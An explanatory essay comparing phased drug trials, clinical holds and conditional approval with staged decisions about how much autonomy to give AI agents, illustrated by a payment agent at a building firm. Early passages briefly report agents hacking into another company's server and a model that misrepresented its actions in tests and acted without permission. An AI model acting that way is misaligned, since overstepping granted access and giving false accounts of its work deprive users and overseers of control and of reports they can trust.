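# Phased Drug Trials and Conditional Approval as a Model for Widening AI Autonomy

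## What is being borrowed from drug regulation?

Phased drug trials and conditional approval are two ways governments let people take a medicine while much about it remains unknown. In phased trials, a company gives the drug to a few people, then to more, and stops if the results are bad. Under conditional approval, a regulator lets the company sell the drug on early evidence, but the company must later run a study to show that the drug works. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and government officials have proposed a similar process for artificial intelligence (AI), usually calling it an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. Nearly all of them have had in mind the decision to release a new AI model. A model that can act by itself also requires repeated decisions, for as long as people use it, about how much to let it do without asking.

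### The path of a drug

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) outlines the path a new medicine takes. A company develops a molecule and tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I checks for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who do. The company then sends the regulator a massive file of trial results and manufacturing data, and the regulator approves the drug for sale or refuses. After approval, the regulator keeps collecting reports of side effects and can order more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

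Four terms recur in accounts of this system. The *sponsor* is the company that tests a drug and applies for its approval, even if someone else discovered it. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *Conditional approval* is early permission to sell a drug, on the condition that further evidence follows. The *confirmatory trial* is the study that must supply this evidence by testing whether the expected benefit is real.

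### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell attribute the path's force to the combination of two powers. Under what they call *approval regulation*, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it goes on to some further activity, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may carry out all, part or none of that activity. Many rules contain only one of these powers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results to the government, but did not make permission depend on the results. A town hall that issues trading licences for a fee controls permission but requires no tests.

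Each power makes the other stronger. A regulator that must rule on a drug needs reliable results, so it has a reason to check how the sponsor ran the trial. The sponsor has a reason to run the trial the regulator's way, because the regulator may reject the drug if the trial was badly run. Regulators also tend to set a higher bar than companies would set for themselves, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Most of the regime's expense comes from those experiments, and little comes from the ruling. Pharmaceutical companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a company with a profitable drug on sale will soon apply for approval of another, and it wants a good reputation with the regulator.

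The regulator loses much of this leverage once it has made its decision. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the US policy research group AI Now Institute, says the FDA has the most power just before a drug goes on sale and is significantly less able to act afterwards. This is a problem for governing AI agents in the same way, because developers and customers can widen what an agent does long after its release. Carpenter and Ezell's definition could still cover these later changes. They give releasing a product only as an example of the "further activity" that a regulator might permit or refuse, and letting an agent spend money could be another.

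### Releasing an agent and trusting it

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a bank's payment system or a company's files, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent's *autonomy* is what it is allowed to do without first getting a human's approval.

Suppose a small building firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. For the first few months, the agent reads invoices and drafts payments, and the bookkeeper approves every one. Then the owner lets it make payments under $200 by itself. A year later it manages the account, deciding whom to pay and when and moving money to cover the bills, while the bookkeeper looks over a monthly statement. Each of these is a *stage*, a level of permitted independence with its own limits and conditions. The underlying model may stay the same throughout, but the *exposure*, meaning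 how much harm a failure can do, grows. If the agent misreads an invoice while it is only drafting, the bookkeeper spends a minute fixing the mistake. In the last stage, the same mistake could send the month's wages to a stranger, and weeks might pass before anybody noticed.

Whether a developer may release the model is a separate question from how much the building firm may let the agent do without review. A sensible person could approve the release but, for now, let the agent handle only the drafts unreviewed.

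Public debate tends to conflate the two. Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'*, a news article about a proposal to test AI models before release, cites an incident as a reason for urgency in which agents working on a task for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into a server of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident raises a worry about systems that act without direct human control, but the proposed remedy is a test before the product goes on sale.

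OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 shows the same mismatch. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that the company held back a new model after it misrepresented its actions in tests and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission. Such failures matter most when nobody is reviewing the work, and OpenAI dealt with them through a decision about release. That may well have been right, since a bookkeeper who approves drafts also depends on an honest account of what the agent did. But a regulator that can only approve or reject a model cannot tell the building firm that the model is fit to draft payments but not yet fit to make them.

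*AI*, a short article from the small Lebanese site Libnanews, does notice the difference. It points out that a mistake in a draft text and a mistaken action in a working system have different consequences, so a useful test must specify what access the model had. The observation is sound, but it is far from a scheme for widening that access.

### Who has asked for an FDA for AI

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told Congress he wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment ..." (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment and outside experts to audit the results. The AI Now Institute reprints his testimony alongside a proposal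 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues for a government licence to deploy a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) widely, and potentially to develop one.

Emilia Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest historical case for regulating AI like drugs. Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in the development of larger models. She retells the story of thalidomide, a sleeping pill that companies also sold for morning sickness in dozens of countries. It caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In 1960 the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the FDA, who found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused approval despite heavy pressure from the company. Javorsky concludes that AI developers should carry the burden of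 proof before release, as drug companies do, and should report harms discovered afterwards.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, said on a podcast in October 2026 that a company cannot simply put a new drug on the market. It has to convince the FDA, which takes "about $1 billion worth of work", and he said this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports a later interview with The Guardian in which he was more specific. He asked for "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority", before a model is released, that it does more good than harm. He also said thalidomide had taught people that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it".

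The AI Now Institute is more guarded than any of these. It calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods carry over best to a particular application, where somebody can check whether the product is safe and works, and badly to the general-purpose model underneath, because nobody can list in advance all the harms it might do. If that is right, the payment agent is a better candidate for drug-style testing than the model inside it. The institute also complains that AI policy dwells on harm and rarely demands proof of benefit. A drug sponsor has to show that the medicine works. By the same standard, whoever wants the agent to manage the account would have to show that this benefits the firm more than an agent that makes only small payments would.

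### The White House and the drug comparison

For a few weeks in 2026, the comparison with drug regulation came close to shaping American policy. In April the AI company Anthropic had limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. By early May the White House was weighing an executive order on vetting new models before release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the order would have set up a working group of executives and officials to design the process. A formal government review was among the options, and some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further and spoke of models "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg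 Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected the next day that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that drug companies must run their trials under the FDA's framework while AI companies test behind closed doors. The administration instead moved toward weaker oversight. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports his reason, which was that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* adds that industry figures and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had lobbied against the draft.

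Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. Under the White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Any binding rule would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

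By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the order Trump signed is not approval regulation at all. It does not require companies to submit models for testing, and it gives officials no power to hold a model back if they dislike the results. Both of these parts of the drug system were dropped in the four weeks between Hassett's remark and Trump's signature.

### The objections

Opponents of an FDA for AI mostly argue that it would be costly, cause delays and favor large firms. The Substack essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* combines these objections, arguing that big firms "can hire lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams" and survive a late launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

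The analyst Alan al-Qareh answered Hinton in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* (roughly, "Is an FDA for AI workable?"). Al-Qareh argues that a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months, so a model that waited years for a licence would be obsolete on release. He would rather make companies buy cover from independent insurers, who would judge how safe the models are, and hold the companies liable for the damage.

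Supporters of the idea concede part of this. Javorsky writes that the cost of drug regulation "effectively prices out many small and medium-sized companies" and that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames regulators' growing aversion to risk for some of the decline.

A writer for the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objects on political grounds, expecting an AI version of the FDA to punish "politically disfavored companies". Even the voluntary order drew this complaint. Juan Londoño, a Cato analyst, told CBN he feared that officials could "weaponize" the security agency's discretion against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration. The Substack essay adds a constitutional objection, that licensing tools which produce speech looks like prior restraint, which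 means blocking speech before anyone has uttered it.

These objections are aimed at a single approval before any sale, and they apply unevenly to a gradual widening of autonomy. Delay would do less harm, because the building firm can use the agent, and its developer can earn money from it, while the agent is still only drafting. The speech argument also looks weaker when the licence covers a bank transfer. The advantage to large firms might grow, since a company with a million customers collects a record of safe operation much faster than a company with fifty. Al-Qareh's six months could also be a harder problem here than it is for release, because if every new model had to start again from drafts, few agents would ever get to manage the account. The danger of political favouritism is the same in both cases, since it arises wherever an official has discretion.

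The proposals help little with any of this because so few of them cover what happens after release. Marcus spoke of large-scale deployment, Altman of tests before deployment, and Hinton of proof before release. Carpenter and Ezell list other proposals that would license the development of models or the running of large datacentres, which would require approval even earlier. They come closest to the building firm's problem when they remark that regulators may want to approve what *deployers* do, because these organisations, which put somebody else's model to work, often choose the safeguards and the monitoring. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that most deployers could test as rigorously as developers can.

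Drug regulation involves much more than the final approval its admirers cite. In the United States, a drug needs a registered status before anyone may study it in people, and the regulator follows the trials at roughly the same pace as the sponsor, long before the drug can be sold. An owner deciding whether to let an AI agent pay small bills is more like the people who decide whether a trial should continue with more patients than the official who signs the final approval.

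## How do drug trials widen exposure step by step?

Each phase of human testing usually exposes more people to the drug than the one before. Section 312.21 of the US federal drug regulations, *Phases of an investigation* (eCFR), defines the phases.

Phase I is the drug's first use in humans. Researchers give rising doses to a small group, usually 20 to 80 people, who may be healthy volunteers or patients. They measure how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and record which side effects appear as the dose goes up. By the end, they must know enough to design a sound Phase II study.

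Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Researchers compare people who take the drug with similar people who do not, and look for common short-term side effects.

Phase III begins once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works. It tests whether the benefits outweigh the risks. According to the FDA, these trials typically involve 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years.

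The phases can overlap, and the rule sets no threshold for moving from one to the next. After Phase I, the sponsor looks at the results and decides whether a larger, more expensive trial is worth running. No official certifies that the drug has finished Phase I, but the FDA can block the next trial if it thinks the risks are unreasonable.

### How many drugs get through

Most drugs fail at some stage of testing, though estimates of the number vary by a factor of two. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used records on 21,143 compounds and compared their results with those of earlier studies. The table shows their figures beside an industry count they reprint.

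| | Phase I to II | Phase II to III | Phase III to approval | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry count, 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |

The biggest difference is in Phase II, probably because of gaps in the records. When a drug appears in Phase I and Phase III but not in Phase II, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed Phase II. Their 13.8% is the share of programmes that reached approval, counted directly, so it is not the product of the other figures in its row. When they apply the older method to their own data, multiplying the rates observed in each phase, the overall figure falls to 6.9%.

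More recent figures are closer to the low end. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* found that drugs entering Phase I had a 6.7% chance of approval and only 28% got through Phase II, based on 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies covering six decades and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering Phase I failed. Some of its authors belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, which could bias their account of the causes, but their range fits the other counts. The chance of approval also depends heavily on the disease. Wong and colleagues put it at 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

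Drugs fail trials for reasons other than danger, so these numbers don't count dangers averted. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to biological causes, which include drugs that did neither harm nor good. Companies dropped the rest for commercial or undisclosed reasons. A low pass rate may also mean that a company is screening more strictly. In Vivo reports that success in Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, as companies began to enrol more patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug worked. This lets them abandon a weak drug before paying for a large trial.

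Even so, according to the table, between 40% and 50% of the drugs that reach Phase III fail there or at approval. All of them had looked good enough in a few hundred patients for someone to fund expensive trials in thousands.

### Setting the first dose

Before Phase I there are no human results, so researchers work out the first dose from animals. They find the highest dose that causes no visible harm in each species they test, then adjust it for body size. The FDA's standard method scales by body surface area, because small animals usually clear a drug faster for their weight than people do, and scaling by weight alone would give too high a dose. For a rat, this means dividing the dose per kilogram by about 6.2, so 62 milligrams per kilogram in rats is equivalent to about 10 in humans. The method then divides by a safety factor, normally at least ten, which gives a first dose of no more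 than 1 milligram per kilogram.

All of this assumes that the drug does roughly the same thing in a rat as in a person, which is often untrue. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that animal tests identify only 19% of serious side effects in humans. Trials therefore need a protection that does not depend on animals. The simplest is to give the first dose to one person and wait, so that nobody else has taken the drug if that person falls ill, though someone has to guess how long to wait.

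### The 3+3 rule

Once the first dose seems safe, researchers need a rule for raising it. The best-known rule, common in cancer trials, is called "3+3". Researchers give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious toxic effect, the next patients get a higher dose. If one does, the researchers treat three more patients at the same dose, and raise it only if none of those three has a serious toxic effect. In every other case they stop raising the dose.

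The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Let p be the probability that a patient has a serious toxic effect at this dose, and suppose that one patient's reaction tells nothing about another's. The chance that all three escape is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them is harmed is 3p(1 − p)², and the trial then moves up only if three more patients escape, which again has probability (1 − p)³. Adding the two routes gives the chance of moving to a higher dose:

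(1 − p)³ [1 + 3p(1 − p)²]

| Share of patients the dose seriously harms | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule often lets a trial move past a harmful dose. When a dose seriously harms three patients in ten, the trial goes higher about half the time. When it harms half of them, the trial still goes higher about one time in six. The rule also errs in the other direction, halting about 9% of the time at a dose that harms only one patient in ten. A toxic effect that strikes one patient in a hundred will almost never stop the trial.

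This rule protects patients by making the trial take many small steps, and very little of the protection comes from the quality of the evidence at any one step. The trial has to pass the rule again at every dose. If three successive doses harm 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, the chance of passing all three is only about 8%, though the chance of passing any single one is much higher. Each decision also puts at most six people at risk before the researchers look at the results again.

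Widening exposure step by step works only if the harm appears before the next group gets its dose. Researchers in cancer trials often watch each group for three or four weeks, but in one famous trial the interval between doses was ten minutes.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug, and the contract research company Parexel ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. In animals, TGN1412 had mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, and researchers had seen no toxic effects.

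The dose looked very cautious. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the 50 that monkeys had tolerated. The FDA's standard method would have allowed a first human dose of about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram.

The timing was much less cautious. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that six men received the drug and two received salt water, with infusions starting ten minutes apart. The earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so by the time the first volunteer could have reported one, the clinic was already starting the sixth infusion.

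All six men who had received the drug developed similar symptoms, starting with headaches and back pain, then nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea, and high fever. After about four hours their blood pressure dropped. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a surge of the proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care or on their way there, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and a disorder that makes blood clot throughout the body. Doctors filtered all six men's blood to do the work of their kidneys.

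Four of the men left intensive care after four to seven days. The other two needed mechanical ventilation. One stayed for 11 days, and the other, a 20-year-old who was the worst affected, stayed for 21. Tissue died on the fingers of both his hands and on all his toes. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006), surgeons had to amputate. All six men survived, but most had headaches afterwards and trouble concentrating or finding words.

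The British regulator tested the same batch of the drug, found no contamination and no errors in how it was made or administered, and concluded that the drug, not the study design, was to blame. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, disagreed, telling the BMJ in *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* that fewer men might have suffered serious effects if the clinic had dosed them one at a time. The timings support him. All six had back pain within 95 minutes of their infusions, so a two-hour gap between volunteers would probably have confined the injuries to one man.

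British government scientists later found that the animal tests had failed because one type of T cell carries the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys. Those cells could not have reacted in a monkey at any dose. Dividing the dose by 500 is a good precaution against a drug that is somewhat more toxic in people than in animals, but it offers little protection against a harm that the animals cannot show.

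The British government asked the scientist Gordon Duff to lead an expert group on such trials, and the group's final report is dated 7 December 2006 (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports the group's main recommendation, which was to give the first dose of a new and potentially risky kind of drug to one person and allow enough time for a reaction before treating anybody else. If a drug acts on the immune system, it may also be better to start with patients than with healthy volunteers. Applied Clinical Trials notes that the group wanted independent specialists to advise before anyone approved a high-risk trial.

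The group also recommended a new way to choose the first dose. Researchers had been starting from the highest dose that did no harm in animals. For high-risk drugs, the group wanted them to start from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person, which means testing the drug on human cells beforehand. Pincock's *Phase I trials need improvement* quotes one scientist who considered this the most important recommendation. By this standard, the dose given at Northwick Park was far too high, because it was enough to occupy roughly nine in ten of the receptors that the drug targets. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency included both the waiting period and the new way of choosing a dose in its guideline.

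Ten years later, these changes did not prevent serious harm in a trial in Rennes, France. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. About eighty volunteers had already taken it at lower doses or for a shorter time without serious harm. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day one of them went to hospital. The next morning, before doctors had worked out what was wrong with him, the clinic gave the other five another dose. He later died, and several of the others had neurological symptoms. The harm appeared only after days of treatment, so waiting a few hours after the first dose would not have revealed it. The European agency revised its guideline again in 2017, with more attention to stopping rules and to what researchers must review before they raise the dose.

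### Stopping a trial that seems to be going well

At Northwick Park, everybody in the room could see that something had gone wrong. Harm can be much harder to recognise in Phase III, where the participants are often already ill and some will die whatever they take. Researchers have to find out whether more of them die on the drug than without it. Doctors can't tell this from treating their patients, because usually neither they nor the patients know who is taking the drug.

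For this reason, large trials usually have a *data monitoring committee*, an independent group that sees the interim results for each treatment and can recommend stopping. The case of torcetrapib, a heart drug from the American company Pfizer, shows how important this committee can be.

Torcetrapib raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, by as much as 90% in an early study of healthy volunteers described in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. Pfizer then funded a Phase III trial called ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen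 by 72.1% and LDL, the bad cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9%. The drug looked very successful judged only by cholesterol, which is a surrogate endpoint.

The committee also reviewed deaths every month, and strokes, heart attacks and similar outcomes every quarter, according to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006). On 30 November 2006, Pfizer was still speaking hopefully about the drug in public. The next day the committee met and found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports. Cardiovascular events and cancers were also more common on torcetrapib, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Pfizer learned of the deaths early on 2 December and by that afternoon had told the FDA that it would halt the trial and abandon the drug.

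A committee that checks the results every month is more likely to mistake chance for harm than one that checks once. Suppose it stopped a trial whenever the gap between the groups was so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. It would wrongly stop 5% of trials of harmless drugs if it looked once, but about 19% if it looked ten times, because each look is another opportunity for chance to produce a large gap. Committees therefore agree on *stopping rules* before a trial begins, and these often require much stronger evidence at the early looks. They may require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The gap on 1 December was hard to attribute to chance. If torcetrapib had made no difference, 133 deaths would split at least as unevenly as 82 to 51 less than 1% of the time.

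The trial was meant to follow patients for four and a half years on average. It ended after a median of 550 days, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), which gives final death rates of 1.2% on torcetrapib and 0.8% without it. In a smaller trial of 3,000 patients, the top of the FDA's typical range, the same rates would have produced about 18 deaths on torcetrapib and 12 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

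Researchers still disagree about why the drug killed people. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers predict human doses, attributes the deaths to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure and a rise in the hormone aldosterone. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that the drug's intended action was itself harmful. The American College of Cardiology reports that patients whose blood pressure rose least died more often (1.5% against 0.9%), which counts against the blood-pressure explanation. The committee did not need to know the cause to justify stopping the trial, because it had a count of deaths and a comparison group.

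### When the regulator orders a stop

A monitoring committee can only recommend. Pfizer did what its committee advised, and the FDA supported the decision. If a sponsor refuses to stop, or if no committee exists, the FDA can impose a *clinical hold*, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. During a hold on a running trial, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants, and it must take existing ones off the drug unless the FDA decides continuing is safer for them.

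The FDA's power to impose a hold also lets trials start without formal approval. A sponsor sends the FDA its plan for human testing and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. In any phase, the FDA can order a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. In Phases II and III, it can also order a hold if the trial's design is clearly too poor to meet its stated aims. When the FDA wrote this rule, one commenter argued that the design standard should also apply to Phase I, because nobody can judge whether a study is safe without asking whether it makes scientific sense. Others wanted to remove the standard for every phase. The agency kept it only for Phases II and III.

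### What even Phase III misses

A side effect such as liver failure can still occur in future patients even if nobody in a trial suffered it. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So when a trial of n people has no cases, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

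Small trials can miss fairly common side effects. If none of the 80 people given a drug in Phase I has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one person in 27. With 300 people the limit is one in 100, and with 3,000 it is one in 1,000. Many trials give the drug to only half their participants, so a Phase III trial with 3,000 patients may support a limit of only one in 500.

If a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will have this reaction. If a million people take the drug after approval, it will kill about a hundred of them.

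The rule of three is also optimistic because it covers only harms that somebody would recognise as side effects. Liver failure in a healthy young patient stands out, but a heart attack in a 60-year-old with heart disease can easily be blamed on the disease. To detect harms of the second kind, a trial needs enough deaths in both groups to compare them, as the torcetrapib trial did. It must also run long enough. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that the painkiller rofecoxib looked safe in short human studies, and only long trials revealed that it caused heart attacks and strokes.

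Finally, the calculation applies only to people like those in the trial. ILLUMINATE enrolled patients aged 45 to 75 and excluded anyone with uncontrolled high blood pressure or a life expectancy below five years. If torcetrapib had been approved, doctors could have prescribed it to the people the trial left out. Some sponsors run further studies after approval, but the FDA says these usually have several thousand participants, still too few to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

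## How does conditional approval work, and how often does proof follow?

Many people with a fatal disease will die before a Phase III trial of a promising drug ends. Conditional approval lets patients have the drug sooner, while the company finishes testing whether it works. Karas's *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* repeats a common description of this arrangement as a social compromise.

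Patients take the biggest risk. Those who take the drug early may live years longer if it works, but if it doesn't, they have put up with side effects for nothing and may have passed up a better treatment. The company earns money from sales either way, so it has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial than it had to hurry the approval, especially if it suspects the result will be bad.

### From AIDS to section 506(c)

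The American version, *accelerated approval*, came out of the AIDS epidemic. In the late 1980s most people with AIDS died within a few years of diagnosis, and activists accused the FDA of letting them die while it waited for complete data. In October 1988 about a thousand activists surrounded the agency's headquarters. Trials that compared death rates were slow, but doctors could count a patient's CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, within weeks of starting treatment. In December 1992 the FDA issued rules that let it approve a drug based on a measure like this, as long as the company then tested whether patients really did better. Congress added accelerated approval to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1997, as section 506(c).

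CD4 counts soon turned out to be an imperfect guide. The Concorde trial, published in full in 1994, studied people with HIV but no symptoms. Those who started the drug zidovudine at once had higher counts than those who waited until they fell ill, but their survival after three years was no better.

### What counts as "reasonably likely"

Section 506(c), in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA may also rely on an early clinical measure reasonably likely to predict an effect on death or lasting harm. It must consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments.

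Under this standard, the company still needs substantial evidence, the ordinary requirement, that the drug changes the surrogate. It may leave partly unproven that changing the surrogate helps patients, and the FDA can accept laboratory findings or studies of how the disease behaves in the population as support for that link. Torcetrapib, which raised HDL but also increased deaths, shows that a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm patients.

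The statute does not set a probability for "reasonably likely", so officials have to judge, and they sometimes refuse. In September 2026, BioSpace, an industry news site, reported that Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had withdrawn a request for accelerated approval of a lung cancer drug because the FDA found the data inadequate. Tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients in the Phase II trial, and the companies had nearly finished enrolling patients in Phase III.

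In other cases the FDA has looked too lenient. In January 2025, the US health department's inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had reviewed (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). The drugs were Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease; Exondys 51, for a muscle-wasting disease; and Makena, for premature birth (Axios, 2025). The FDA approved all three over objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For two, it considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. This is risky because searching a trial's data afterward can often turn up a group of patients in whom the drug seems to work.

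Three doubtful decisions out of 24 are too few to condemn the whole programme. The inspector general wanted the FDA to define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed and took no action, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026.

### Imatinib

Imatinib, which Novartis sells as Gleevec, is a very strong case for early approval. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer in which two chromosomes swap pieces and produce an abnormal enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks this enzyme. Without effective treatment, the disease progresses slowly for a few years, then turns into an acute leukaemia that usually kills within months.

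The first patient took imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, in June 1998. In Phase I, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. Interferon, the standard drug, had already failed in all 54. Novartis then ran three Phase II trials in about a thousand patients, with no comparison group. For patients in the slow phase of the disease, the main surrogate endpoint was the share of bone marrow cells that still carried the abnormal chromosome. In about half of these patients, most of the abnormal cells disappeared. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 10 May 2001, less than three years after the first dose.

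Novartis had already enrolled 1,106 newly diagnosed patients in a Phase III trial called IRIS, which compared imatinib with interferon plus a chemotherapy drug. After 18 months, researchers found no abnormal chromosome in an estimated 76% of the imatinib group and 14.5% of the interferon group. The disease had not advanced in 97% of the imatinib group and 91.5% of the interferon group. The FDA converted the original approval to a regular one in December 2003, after longer follow-up of the Phase II patients showed that most responses had lasted. Ten years after IRIS began, about 83% of the patients who had started on imatinib were alive.

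If the FDA had waited until December 2003, patients would have waited another two and a half years for imatinib, and many of those with advanced disease would have died before they could get it. Approving it early was also fairly safe, because the abnormal chromosome causes the leukaemia, so a drug that gets rid of the cells carrying it is very likely to help. HDL had no such direct connection to heart attacks. Whether accelerated approval is a good policy depends on how many of the drugs approved this way resemble imatinib in these respects.

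### The European version

The European Union has granted *conditional marketing authorisations* since 2006. *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the European Medicines Agency's review of the first ten years, lists the four conditions for granting one. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, and the drug must meet a need that existing treatments do not. The company must be likely to supply the data still missing at approval. The benefit to public health of having the drug now must also outweigh the risk of approving it without those data.

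The European permission lasts for one year. Under the European Union (2006) regulation, the company should apply to renew it six months before it expires, and the agency should give its opinion within 90 days. The yearly renewal makes the regulator look at the drug again even if nobody has complained, but a company that applies on time keeps its permission until officials have decided. An American accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

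Josephson (2024) explains that the European permission covers a product with incomplete data, while the American one covers a particular use of a drug that has shown an effect on a surrogate endpoint.

By June 2016 the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations and converted 11 into standard ones. Another 17 were still conditional, none for longer than five years, and companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked or suspended any. These figures come from a review by the agency that ran the programme, and the lack of revocations could reflect either careful choices or a reluctance to remove drugs. The review gives some evidence of careful choices, since 22 other attempts to get a conditional authorisation failed, all because the agency thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

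### How often proof arrives

Most accelerated approvals eventually become regular ones. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 278 accelerated approvals in the programme's first three decades. In the first decade, 65% were for infectious diseases, as expected of a route designed for HIV drugs. Between 2012 and 2021, 83% were for cancer, for which researchers had well-established surrogate endpoints and more new drugs to test.

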